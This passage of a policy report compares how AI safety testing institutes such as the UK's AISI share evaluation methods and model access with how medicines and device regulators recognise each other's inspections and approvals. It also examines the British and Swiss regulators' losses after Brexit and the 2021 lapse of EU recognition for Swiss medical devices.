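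The most detailed advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting the prompt and settings until a model shows what it can do. A tester who makes these adjustments on the same questions that produce the final score may end up with a prompt that suits those questions and little else. The score will then be too high. AISI's solution, which the network adopted, is to divide the questions into three separate groups:

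- The tester reads two to five questions closely to see how the model behaves.
- The tester adjusts the prompt and settings on about 70% to 80% of the questions.
- The tester keeps the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run.

Holding back questions for the final run protects against inflated scores but makes the scores less precise. If a set has 100 questions and the tester keeps 24 for the final run, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 10 if all 100 counted. The network accepts that testers with very large sets can use a smaller share for adjustments.

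### Inspect and its users

AISI's most widely used contribution to other people's testing is Inspect, software that anyone can download for free. A tester gives it a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, deals with errors and records what happened. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one without rewriting the test.

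Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Epoch AI runs benchmarks on it, and METR chose it to replace in-house software. In the July guidance, the network recommends both Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean alternative. Singapore used Moonshot for its part of the third joint exercise, so use of Inspect is not universal even among the network's members.

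Without Inspect, these testers would have used Moonshot or written their own tools, as METR had done, so AISI cannot take credit for their tests. Inspect has more likely saved them time and made their records easier to compare. AISI's choices about what to record also become other testers' habits.

None of this depends on early access. Users could keep running Inspect when AISI lost access to Mythos 5, and AISI can keep the software up to date with public models. But Inspect's openness also limits what AISI gains from it. AISI cannot threaten to take Inspect away, and if its work on the software declined, users could copy the code and continue without it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard and lower costs for new British testing firms. They think this would require sustained government support.

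### From AISI's protocol towards a formal standard

AISI published the three-way division of questions in its own elicitation protocol, which the network cites in the July guidance. All ten members therefore endorse a British method, at least as advice.

The guidance's influence is much harder to trace after that. It cannot have shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025, a year before the guidance. The code would still be a natural place to apply it, since the AI Office belongs to the network and also carries out the AI Act. The network notes that the code requires evaluations to measure what they claim to, to hold up outside the test, and to be reproducible. A developer could now use the three-way division to help satisfy the code, because a score on unseen questions is better evidence of a model's ability, but no developer is publicly known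 to have done so.

Formal standards bodies have not publicly adopted it either. The G7 ministers gave the network an opening by naming it alongside those bodies, and Britain and Canada have promised to work on standards that both countries' testers could use. For now, the network aims only to make members' results comparable. It does not ask members to accept each other's findings in place of their own.

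AISI did not need privileged access to devise the three-way division. Machine learning researchers have long held back some data for a final check, and anyone can use an open-weight model to show why this is useful. AISI added a clear procedure for testing language models. But its years of hands-on work with closed models probably made other institutes more willing to follow that procedure, and an institute that had never tested a strong model might have found it harder to get others to listen.

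### Would an excluded institute write outdated methods?

Advice to keep test questions unseen will stay useful whatever models can do, but advice on how hard a task should be, how much computing power to allow and what behaviour to watch for has to change with each generation of models. An institute with access only to older models would not have known, for instance, to watch for the original security research that CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) highlights in OpenAI's runs on Zero Energy.

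The worry is therefore justified for the design of difficult tests, but it is a much less convincing explanation of the gaps in the July guidance. AISI and CAISI had been testing the strongest agents for years when the network left agents out of the guidance. The members discussed best practice in San Diego in December 2025, published a list of points they agreed on in February, and finished the guidance in July. Ten governments that need seven months to agree on a text will struggle to keep up with the models, regardless of who has access to them. The network has promised to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

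Singapore moved faster on its own. In October 2026, around the time it signed its memorandum with Anthropic, its media and technology regulator published a four-step guide to testing agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reports that the regulator also launched a scheme to accredit private testing firms. The guide is for organisations that want to check agents for safety and reliability, most of which use models already on the market. To write this kind of standard, a regulator needs to know how businesses use agents more than it needs early access to the next model.

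### Is a neutral institute more trusted?

CAISI's stated aims give some support to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's idea of AISI as an honest broker. A government worried about American dominance may be wary of standards from an agency that promises to advance US interests, and may prefer a British coordinator. AISI could fill this role even without access to the models, and being excluded might make it look more independent of the American companies.

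There is little evidence that this has happened, however. Britain got the coordinator's job while AISI still had good access, so the appointment does not show that other governments value neutrality on its own. The July guidance draws most heavily on an American draft from NIST, and the February list reflected many of CAISI's projects. Britain is also a close intelligence ally of the United States. Chinese developers and officials, who are not represented in the network, have little reason to consider Britain neutral.

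American companies may settle their own rules first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to set minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the published terms give the network no role. The auditors could still use Inspect or follow the July guidance, since both are free. But the network has not yet written its guidance on agents, and the auditors may have their own methods by the time it does.

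## How medicines regulators recognise each other's work

Medicines regulators have gone further than the network of AI institutes, which does not ask its members to accept each other's findings in place of their own. The United States and the European Union accept each other's routine factory inspections, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Britain practises reliance, using other countries' approvals of medicines to reach its own decisions faster without offering anything in return. Both arrangements spare regulators a lot of repeated work. Neither would give an AI institute a model to test, because medicines regulators get their access through licensing laws.

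### The US–EU agreement on factory inspections

Companies that make medicines have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to keep every batch safe and consistent, and regulators inspect their factories to check that they do. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's GMP inspections, but they never fully implemented this part of the agreement, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For years, FDA and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if the factory had a strong record.

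The two sides revised the agreement in 2017, after nearly three years of preparation. By then each had been studying how the other worked. The EU assessed the FDA as a single body and approved it in the middle of 2017. The FDA had to assess every EU country separately, because each has its own inspectors and some freedom in how it applies EU law. It went through three steps for each country:

- FDA staff watched the EU's own auditors examine the national authority, including its inspectors at work in a factory. The auditors used 78 indicators based on an international scheme to which more than 50 regulators belong.
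- The FDA then reviewed the authority's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and a sample of its inspection reports.
- Finally, it decided whether the authority was "capable". A capable authority has legal power to inspect, enough money, trained inspectors and the means to act against bad medicines. It does not have to copy the FDA's procedures.

The FDA recognised the first countries, including France and Italy, in November 2017. It recognised Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The FDA took five years to assess all 28 countries then in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. It did not finish the same exercise for veterinary medicines until May 2026.

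Inspection reports can contain trade secrets, so the two sides also needed a legal way to exchange the reports. A 2012 US law lets the FDA share some trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's consent. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government can protect the information, and that government must promise in writing to do so.

The agreement covers much less than everything a medicines regulator does:

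| Regulator's work | Does each side accept the other's? |
|---|---|
| Routine inspections of factories in the other's territory | Normally, for most medicines |
| Inspections in other countries, such as India | Optional; EU authorities have decided case by case since October 2025 |
| Inspections tied to an application for a particular medicine | Not routinely |
| Inspections of factories that make human vaccines | Not yet |
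| Decisions to approve a medicine or punish a company | No |

Both sides also keep the right to inspect any factory themselves at any time.

### A factory that supplies both markets

Suppose a company makes blood-pressure tablets at a plant in Ireland and sells them in Europe and the United States. Before the FDA recognised the Irish authority in June 2018, the plant could expect routine visits from both Irish and American inspectors. Now the Irish inspectors visit, and the FDA asks for their report. FDA experts can question the inspectors about what they saw. If the answers satisfy them, the FDA postpones its own visit and sends its staff to a riskier plant.

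If the Irish inspectors find badly cleaned machines, their authority can issue a statement of non-compliance, which stops the company from selling the plant's products in the EU. The FDA does not have to do the same. It might send the company a warning letter, or inspect the plant itself.

If the company later wants to make a new heart drug at the plant, it has to apply for approval on each side of the Atlantic. The FDA may send its own inspectors, because it tailors pre-approval inspections to each application, but it can use the Irish report to help decide whether a visit is necessary.

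The agreement also helps with shipments in the other direction. If the company has a second plant in Ohio, it can export tablets it made and tested in the United States to Europe without having them tested again on arrival. According to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019), from the Finnish regulator Fimea, a qualified person in Europe, an expert legally responsible for the batch, still has to certify and release it.

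### How many inspections the agreement has saved

The clearest figures come from the early years. In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, Abdoo (2019), a senior FDA official, wrote that the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. That is about 75 a year from November 2017, although most EU countries joined partway through that period. According to the FDA's quality report for 2019, quoted in the trade article *MRA*, the agency's routine EU inspections fell by 25% that year. Each side can also ask the other to inspect a factory on its behalf. By the end of 2019, European inspectors had done this 29 times and American inspectors 14 times.

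The numbers have since grown but are now harder to interpret. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the year to September 2025 counts 393 foreign inspections the agency recognised, 368 of them in the EU. The agency probably avoided fewer inspections than that, because it might not have carried out all of these itself. It still inspected 227 sites in the EU that year, but this figure includes makers of medical devices, which the agreement does not cover.

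Even the regulators know little about how these agreements affect patients. Abdoo cited a US National Academies committee that studied such agreements around the world, some of them decades old, and found surprisingly little data on whether they work.

### Britain's one-sided procedure

Since January 2024, companies have been able to use a medicine's approval abroad to get a British licence faster. *International Recognition Procedure*, guidance from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, lists the "reference regulators" it trusts: those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. The procedure does not require any of them to accept British decisions in return.

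Simple cases take Route A. The foreign approval must be less than two years old, and the company must make the medicine in the same way. Route B accepts approvals up to ten years old and handles harder cases, such as the first medicine of a new type or one with only conditional approval abroad. The MHRA publishes how long each route takes:

| Route to a British licence | Time limit | Median in September 2026 |
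|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Route A | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recognition, Route B | 110 days | 109 days |
| Full British review, known ingredient | 210 days | 200 days |
| Full British review, new active ingredient | 210 days | 86 days |

Relying on another regulator is not always faster. In September the MHRA's median time was shorter for full reviews of new ingredients than for Route B applications, although one month's median may rest on only a few applications. Route B can also take longer than 110 days, because the MHRA can stop the clock for up to 60 days while the company answers questions.

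Regulators can rely on each other's work more easily when their rules are similar. In 2025 the official in charge of the UK's recognition procedure said that companies using an EU approval could expect a licence within 60 days, but that companies using an approval from another regulator might wait longer. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* attributes the difference to the similarity between EU and British requirements.

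The MHRA makes its own decision and can refuse an application if it finds the evidence too weak. The company must submit its full file on the medicine, every available version of the foreign regulator's assessment, and a list of any differences between the two applications. The assessment must be unredacted except for personal information, and it must come from a regulator that did its own full review rather than relying on another regulator's.

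The foreign regulator does not have to send the MHRA anything. If the FDA stopped communicating with British officials, a company could still submit the FDA's assessment of its medicine, and would want to because it needs the licence.

### Why recognition does not create access

With few exceptions, a company cannot sell a new medicine in Britain, the EU or the United States until the regulator has approved it, and the regulator will not approve it without data. The FDA also has a legal right to enter the factories it regulates at reasonable times. The regulators had these powers before they recognised each other's work, and the powers do not depend on that recognition. If the FDA stopped sharing inspection reports, European authorities would have more factories to visit, but companies that wanted to sell in Europe would still have to let inspectors in.

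A medicines regulator that can no longer rely on another regulator's work has to repeat that work itself, but an AI institute that loses access to a model has nothing to test. AISI was in this position when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. If CAISI had promised to accept AISI's test results, the promise would have had no effect for that model, because AISI had no results to offer.

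A promise in the other direction would have been more useful. If CAISI had shared its findings on Mythos 5.1, AISI could have warned British officials about the model's abilities without testing it. But the US government would have had to cooperate, and it was restricting British access in September. AISI could not have got the findings from Anthropic either. Drug companies give the MHRA the FDA's assessments because they need a British licence, and Anthropic did not need one.

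Recognition could still help institutes that do have access. Developers dislike repeating the same test in several countries, and Meta's Nick Clegg complained about this in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will not want repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence. If one institute's tests counted in several countries, developers might be more willing to give it longer and deeper access to their models. Whether institutes could reach such an agreement depends on how far they share the conditions that allowed medicines regulators to do so.

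### Agreed standards and audited competence

American and European inspectors check factories against largely the same principles, but AI testers have no comparable set of principles. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even how much models help with cyber attacks and weapons. The international network's July guidance is a start, but its scope is narrow.

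Regulators can recognise each other's work without having identical standards, as the FDA's definition of a capable authority shows. The harder problem for AI testing institutes is that they test for different purposes. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, a paper by its French counterpart advises testers with limited resources to first settle which decision their work will inform. This is sensible, but a test designed for a French decision may not help with a British one. The FDA has the same difficulty with inspections before approval, which is why it does not routinely accept European ones. Pre-deployment testing of AI models resembles those inspections more than routine factory visits, so institutes would be starting with the kind of work that medicines regulators have found hardest to share.

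No AI testing institute has audited another in the way the FDA audited European regulators. Institutes could do this without access to new models. A third party could plant a flaw in an open-weight model, and two institutes could each test the model and compare what they found. They could also inspect each other's security, which has mattered more since AISI's July incident. This would be much less work than auditing 28 countries, though the FDA's audits took five years, which is longer than AISI has existed.

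AISI would not pass the FDA's test for a capable authority, however skilled its staff, because it has no legal power to inspect developers and cannot itself act against an unsafe model. CAISI has the same weaknesses. The EU's AI Office comes closer to meeting the test. Institutes could drop the requirements for inspection and enforcement powers and recognise each other only as technical laboratories, but their findings would then carry no more legal force abroad than at home.

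### A legal claim to data

The comparison with medicines is weakest on access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant access to AI models one release at a time. An institute therefore can't promise a foreign partner regular reports.

Even when testing went ahead, confidentiality would be an obstacle to sharing the results. Congress had to pass a law before the FDA could share certain trade secrets without asking the company. CAISI would probably need each developer's consent, or a similar law, to give AISI a full report. AISI would find it even harder to obtain some American findings, such as those from the National Security Agency's classified test of hacking ability.

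### Products that stay the same

The MHRA relies on a foreign approval only if the company is selling the same product, with the same ingredients in the same amounts and in the same form. Recognition works well for such products because they don't change from one year to the next. If a regulator spends two months reading another regulator's assessment, the assessment still describes the medicine that patients will take.

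AI models rarely stay current long enough for this kind of review. If a British office had begun a 60-day review of American findings on Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it would have finished on 6 June, three days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5. A developer can also change a closed model's safeguards without changing its name. After Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, for example, earlier test results would no longer have described the model's safeguards.

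Institutes could partly address this by agreeing which changes to a model require a new test. The MHRA similarly sends a medicine to Route B if its manufacturing process is substantially different. Open-weight models are easier to handle because two institutes can check that they have exactly the same file. But institutes have the least need to recognise each other's tests of these models, since each can download and test them.

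Factory inspections are a better comparison in one respect, because inspectors examine how a company works and the FDA treats their findings as useful for some time afterwards, even though it calls each inspection "a snapshot in time". A company's procedures for monitoring its models or protecting them from theft probably change more slowly than the models do. Institutes could start by recognising each other's checks of these procedures if they wanted work that would stay valid for a year.

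### Something to offer in return

Agreements like the one on inspections are trade agreements, as the EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* explains. Each side had factories that the other wanted to inspect and a large market that the other's companies wanted to supply. The official announcement that the agreement was fully in force, carried in Wired-Gov's *EU-U.S. trade talks* (2019), presented it as part of a wider trade agenda that President Trump and the head of the European Commission had agreed. The FDA also benefited directly, because it could send inspectors elsewhere.

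Britain has much less to exchange in AI, because the United States rarely needs British help to reach American developers. Britain can offer skilled testers instead. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The article is an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, written by a fellow whom Google sponsors. If its account is correct, this is some of the best evidence that AISI's work protects Americans too.

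But OpenAI and the US government got this benefit without recognising anything. They would have reason to guarantee access in return only if Britain might otherwise withhold its help, and AISI is unlikely to keep quiet about a flaw that could help someone make a weapon. Britain would have a stronger bargaining position if it could negotiate AI testing together with other matters, as the EU did with trade. Brookings (2023) noted that some trade agreements, including Britain's with New Zealand, already contain commitments to cooperate on AI standards and mutual recognition, though an agreement with the United States would matter far more to AISI.

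Reliance avoids this problem because it requires nothing in return. Britain could use CAISI's published findings in its own advice now. But it would then depend on what the US government chose to publish, and the CEPA article suggests that many governments do not want to rely on American assessments, especially classified ones.

### Proposals for recognising AI evaluations

Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, has already suggested that AI institutions with similar functions could recognise each other's work. The network of institutes had similar ambitions and promised "complementarity and interoperability" in its founding statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* observed that the statement did not define specific ways to achieve them.

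OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) comes closer to a concrete plan. It calls for yearly audits of large developers under common standards that would allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". CAISI would certify private assessors, and US agencies could use only frontier models that had been through a "recognized safety evaluation". The paper does not explain which countries would accept whose audits, or what they would do if two auditors disagreed.

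Khan objects that this plan assumes tests and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to create. The American state laws, EU code and voluntary commitments that OpenAI wants to build on also use different definitions, thresholds and report formats, so an audit that satisfied one might leave out what another requires. These are strong objections to recognising AI audits soon, but not to working towards it. The United States and the EU took two decades to make their agreement on medicines work, even though they started with far better standards.

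At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) welcomed the offer but warned that voluntary standards would amount to suggestions. Another drawback for Britain is that the plan would give the leading role to the government that had shut AISI out five days earlier.

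An older proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), would let countries keep different standards. It cites a medical device scheme in which regulators approve private auditors, and a single audit covers the rules of every participating country where the manufacturer wants to sell. By August 2018 there were 14 such auditors, some still on probation. An AI developer could similarly have one evaluator run the British, Japanese and American tests in a single visit. But device makers submit to these audits because they want to sell in those markets, and AI developers would need a comparable reason.

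If developers could choose their evaluator, they might choose a lenient one. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The British medicines procedure carries the same risk, because companies pick which of the seven regulators' approvals to use. In response, the MHRA makes each company disclose whether any of the other regulators has refused the medicine, and why.

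## How Britain and Switzerland fared when recognition ended

Two competent regulators have lost their roles in the EU's regulatory system for political reasons. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, helped approve medicines for the whole EU until Britain left. Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, oversaw medical devices jointly with EU authorities until 2021, when a dispute over a wider treaty ended the arrangement. Both have now been outside the system for more than five years, long enough for effects to appear that could not have appeared during AISI's 17-day exclusion in 2026.

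A regulator in this position can lose its influence over other authorities' decisions, the information they used to share with it, and its power to decide what companies may sell in its own country. The British and Swiss regulators quickly lost influence and information but kept most of that power.

### Britain's part in European approvals

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU can apply once to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA calls on experts from national regulators, as Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *EMA redistributes evaluation work from UK* explains. One of them, the rapporteur, leads the scientific assessment and prepares the report on which the agency bases its recommendation. The rapporteur can steer the other experts towards particular weaknesses in the evidence, but does not decide alone.

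Britain did far more than an equal share of this work among the EU's 28 members. According to Pink Sheet's *Massive Reallocation of UK Rapporteurships Likely As EMA Plans For Future* (2017), Britain oversaw almost one in four human medicines ever approved through the EMA. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the MHRA's chief executive told ministers the agency also sat on the EMA's management board and chaired three of five scientific committees.

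The MHRA began to lose this influence long before Britain left. By October 2017, the June 2016 referendum was already affecting the MHRA's role in assessing new applications (Pink Sheet's *Brexit Already Affecting UK Regulator’s Role In Marketing Authorizations*). A rapporteur usually follows a medicine for years, so anyone who chose a British one could expect to need a replacement. In 2018 the EMA and the remaining members finished moving more than 370 human and veterinary medicines from British regulators to new rapporteurs (EMA's *Redistribution of UK's portfolio of centrally authorised products*).

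Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 and immediately lost its votes in the EMA and on EU committees. RAPS reported that Britain would still respect those bodies' decisions on drugs and devices. The MHRA therefore had to follow decisions it could not vote on during the eleven-month transition period.

The MHRA could still act alone at home. On 2 December 2020 it authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, 19 days before the EU did, using an emergency power that EU law left to national authorities. Losing its European votes had not taken away its skilled staff, its access to the company's data or its legal power to decide.

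When the transition ended, the MHRA lost access to EudraVigilance, the database in which European regulators pool reports of suspected side effects. It has been without access since January 2021. Pooling matters most for rare reactions. For example, if a drug harmed one patient in 100,000, and 50,000 people took it in Britain and 400,000 in the EU, the chance of at least one case would be about 39% in Britain and 98% in the EU. The MHRA can still learn about European cases from the manufacturer or from what the EU publishes, but possibly later and in less detail.

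Other British regulators had the same problem. UK Parliament's *Regulating after EU Exit*, which covers bodies such as the chemicals regulator, told them to make up for the loss of EU data sharing and find new ways to influence other countries.

Under the trade agreement that Britain and the EU signed in December 2020, each side still accepts the other's inspections of medicine factories, much as the EU and the United States do. But the agreement gave Britain no role in EMA assessments, and neither side has to accept the other's approvals. The EU also stopped accepting British tests of individual batches of medicine, although Britain kept accepting European ones.

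### Fees, staff and approval times

The EMA pays national regulators for their assessments, so the MHRA lost income along with influence. PoliticsHome's *Brexit Has Left A £30m Funding Black Hole At Medicines Regulator* cites sources who heard a senior official say that the regulatory changes could cost the agency £20 million to £30 million. According to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament, the agency's fee income was £124 million in 2018/19, and preparations for Brexit had already reduced it. If the official meant a yearly cost, it would equal between a sixth and a quarter of that income.

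The MHRA then planned to cut about 300 jobs from a workforce of 1,200, according to Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans*. Lost EU fees were one of four reasons for the plan, so Brexit was probably not the only cause.

British patients might also wait longer for new medicines. An application to the EMA used to cover Britain. Companies now need a separate British approval, and *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* describes fears that some would not apply for it, because Britain makes up only 2.4% of the world market.

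How long patients wait depends on when the company applies and how fast the regulator works. The MHRA now seems fast enough. In September 2026, its median times were within its limits for the main types of application, and RAPS's *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report* records more approvals in 2025-2026. But the MHRA cannot make companies apply early. When it relies on a foreign approval under the procedure it introduced in 2024, it also has to wait for the other regulator to finish.

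There is less evidence about companies' choices. In a report from the drug industry's British association, ABPI (2024), one contributor wrote that Britain was falling behind comparable countries as an early market for new medicines. The contributor wanted both a better-funded MHRA and closer work with NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their price to the health service. A company may launch late in Britain because of the price it expects, whatever the regulator does. The MHRA and NICE have since started a joint process that the MHRA says brings medicines to patients three to six months sooner. Longer-term evidence on the MHRA's approvals since Brexit is still limited, according to *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK*.

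### Why Swiss devices lost recognition

Before a company can sell a riskier medical device, such as a pacemaker, in Europe, an independent certifier has to check that the device meets the rules. For about twenty years, Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's certificates under a mutual recognition agreement.

On 26 May 2021 stricter EU rules on devices took effect. Switzerland adopted equivalent rules, but the agreement still referred to the old ones, and the EU refused to update it. The refusal was over a wider treaty about Switzerland's part in the single market, not the safety of Swiss devices. The two sides had been negotiating that treaty since 2014, and the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) explained that the EU had always made a full update conditional on it.

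The Swiss government broke off the treaty talks that same day, but the EU had set its condition earlier. In March the Commission had offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest. The two sides could not agree on the terms, so recognition ended without a transition.

As soon as recognition ended, Swiss manufacturers needed a representative based in the EU and an EU certifier for new devices of medium or high risk. Certificates from SQS, the only Swiss certifier, were no longer valid in the EU, even for devices already on sale.

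### What the lapse cost companies

The industry association Swiss Medtech forecast costs to manufacturers of 114 million Swiss francs at first and 75 million a year after that, MedTech Dive reported. Nearly four years later, the Swiss government published *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte* (Eichler, Apreda and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy INFRAS that estimated much lower costs.

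| Estimate | Who pays | One-off cost (million francs) | Yearly cost (million francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Medtech, forecast | Manufacturers | 114 | 75 |
| Eichler and colleagues, 2025 | Manufacturers | 31.5 | 7.5 |
| Eichler and colleagues, 2025 | Importers | 39 | 21 |

The 2025 figures are rough because they come from interviews with only 14 manufacturers and 12 importers and leave out lost sales. But the researchers could ask companies what they had spent, while the association had to guess in advance and had an interest in showing that the problem was serious. The government was also seeking support for a new deal with the EU, so low estimates did not help its case.

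Swiss Medtech told The Swiss Times that barriers in both directions cost 300 million francs a year, about ten times the yearly total from Eichler and colleagues. Its *Trade barrier for Swiss medical devices costs time and money* reports that manufacturers expected approval delays of one year on average and about a billion francs in lost sales over three years. The industry's revenue nevertheless rose from 20.8 billion francs in 2021 to 23.4 billion in 2023, according to the SME Portal's *Swiss medtech industry continues to grow* (2024). Revenue might have grown faster with recognition, but the lapse clearly did not do the industry severe damage.

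The average cost was low, but some companies suffered serious harm. Eichler and colleagues found that the yearly cost was at most 0.06% of EU sales for large manufacturers, but about 1% for small ones. A quarter of the manufacturers interviewed had one-off costs of 9.3% or more. Two of the 14 moved production or distribution to the EU, at least partly because of the lapse.

### What Swissmedic could no longer see

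Before the lapse, if Swissmedic received a report that a German-made pacemaker had failed, it could ask the German authorities to question the manufacturer, consult the EU's databases and agree with other regulators on who would follow up. After the lapse, it had to work through the manufacturer's Swiss representative or importers, of which there might be several. European authorities could already have important evidence about the pacemaker without Swissmedic knowing.

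Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* confirmed that the agency would have no official access to Eudamed, the EU's new device database, or to the groups that coordinated surveillance. According to Eichler and colleagues, the EU excluded Swiss officials from 14 working groups in all, which discuss how to interpret the rules and how they should change. Switzerland still wanted its rules to match the EU's, so it had to copy others' interpretations after they became public, without a chance to argue for its own.

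The EU had also represented Switzerland in the main international forum of device regulators. Swissmedic joined the forum's working groups itself, and it took nearly two years to become an official observer, in 2023. Observer status let it attend management committee meetings without being a full member.

Swissmedic spent about 6 million francs on a Swiss database to replace some of the missing information. Companies have had to register their devices there since July 2026, five years after the lapse. The database shows, in one place for the first time, which devices are on the Swiss market and who is responsible for them. It does not include EU inspectors' findings about those devices.

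The extra work needed about 19 more full-time staff, at a cost of 4.6 million francs a year. Swissmedic told the researchers it had no sign that unsafe or non-compliant devices stayed on sale longer in Switzerland than in the EU. Swissmedic was judging its own performance, but the researchers also heard of no serious harm to patients or supplies in their other interviews.

### Accepting foreign approvals without anything in return

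Switzerland limited the damage by continuing to accept devices certified in the EU, even though the EU no longer accepted Swiss certificates. Foreign manufacturers had to appoint a Swiss representative and report serious incidents to Swissmedic, but they did not need a second certificate.

This one-sided acceptance worked well for keeping hospitals supplied. Eichler and colleagues estimate that about 50 Swiss manufacturers had to switch to an EU certifier. If Switzerland had insisted on its own certificates, all 660 Swiss manufacturers would have needed two certificates, as would foreign companies selling there. Some imported products still disappeared, more because of the stricter rules than the lapse in recognition, but buyers could usually find substitutes.

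Britain made a similar choice. From 2021 the MHRA could use the EU's approval of a medicine to reach its own decision faster, and a 2024 procedure let it use approvals from other trusted regulators too. In both countries, patients benefited from foreign assessments that their own regulators did not have to repeat.

However, one-sided acceptance weakens a country's bargaining position. EU manufacturers had little reason to press Brussels for a new agreement because they kept fairly easy access to Swiss hospitals, even as Swiss manufacturers lost similar access to the EU market. Switzerland could have threatened to stop accepting EU devices, but carrying out the threat would have hurt its own patients first.

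The Swiss parliament now wants more choice and has instructed the government to admit medical devices from outside Europe's regulatory system, particularly those approved by the American FDA. Ministers set out guidelines for this in April 2025, according to *Regulierungsfolgenabschätzung (RFA) zur Einführung einer Aufsichtsabgabe für Medizinprodukte* (Bischof, Roth and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Swiss government. Hospitals would depend less on EU decisions but more on decisions made in Washington, where Switzerland also has no vote.

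### Where matters stand in 2026

Britain and the EU have not restored the MHRA's role in the EMA. The MHRA has found other partners, including the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, with which it shares reviews of new medicines through a group called Access. Each member still makes its own decisions, so Britain can influence the others through good assessments but cannot outvote them.

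Switzerland is closer to returning. Its talks with the EU stopped in May 2021 and resumed in March 2024, according to Chambers' *Life Sciences 2025*. Negotiators finished a new package that December, and the European Parliament approved it with 584 votes in November 2026, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*. Recognition will not return unless Switzerland also ratifies the package.

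Britain and Switzerland also have an agreement with each other on mutual recognition of conformity assessment, the checks that show a product meets the rules. They signed it in December 2025, and it reached the British Parliament in September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Work package for Agreement, done at Bern on 11 December 2025*. It cannot restore either country's place in the EU's system.

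Swissmedic's device surveillance cost 24.1 million francs in 2024, and Bischof and colleagues calculate that federal funding fell 9.7 million short. Officials set that funding in 2017, assuming Swissmedic would share the work with European partners. Eichler and colleagues attribute 4.6 million francs a year to the lapse in recognition, a little under half of the shortfall, and consider that a minimum. Stricter rules probably explain much of the rest.

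The agency has been covering the gap from its reserves, which people interviewed for the study expected to run out by 2030. It plans to cut 45 full-time posts by 2028, and the government is considering a levy on manufacturers and importers. After the study ended, the government offered an extra 2.7 million francs for 2027, on condition that the cuts go ahead.

### Which losses came first and which were permanent

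| | How quickly the regulators lost it | How much they have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over EU decisions | Britain over about three years, starting before it left; Switzerland almost at once | None inside the EU, some through other international groups |
| Shared information | As soon as each arrangement ended | Part of it, slowly and at their own expense |
| Authority at home | They kept the legal power, but money and expertise came under pressure over several years | Depends on new funding; some expertise may never return |

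Britain lost influence before anything else because other countries foresaw its exit and planned around it. The EMA did not wait to see whether a later treaty would let British experts continue. Once other countries had taken over the 370 medicines, the EMA had less need to ask Britain back.

Money and expertise took longer to lose, but expertise may be the hardest to rebuild. SQS closed its device business after most of its certificates lost their value. It told Eichler and colleagues that starting again would take at least three years and cost 3 million to 5 million francs, that specialists were hard to find, and that its old customers might not return. It was therefore unlikely to reenter the business even if the EU restored recognition. SQS was a private certifier and Swissmedic has survived, but an institute that loses its specialists during a long exclusion could also struggle to rebuild.

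### Why an AI institute could lose more

Both regulators kept the legal power to refuse products, so companies still had to answer to them. AISI has no such power, so these two cases are close to the best outcome an excluded AI institute could hope for.

Swissmedic could also take five years to complete a database because many of the devices in it stay on sale for years. An AI institute that took five years to replace its sources would miss many generations of models.

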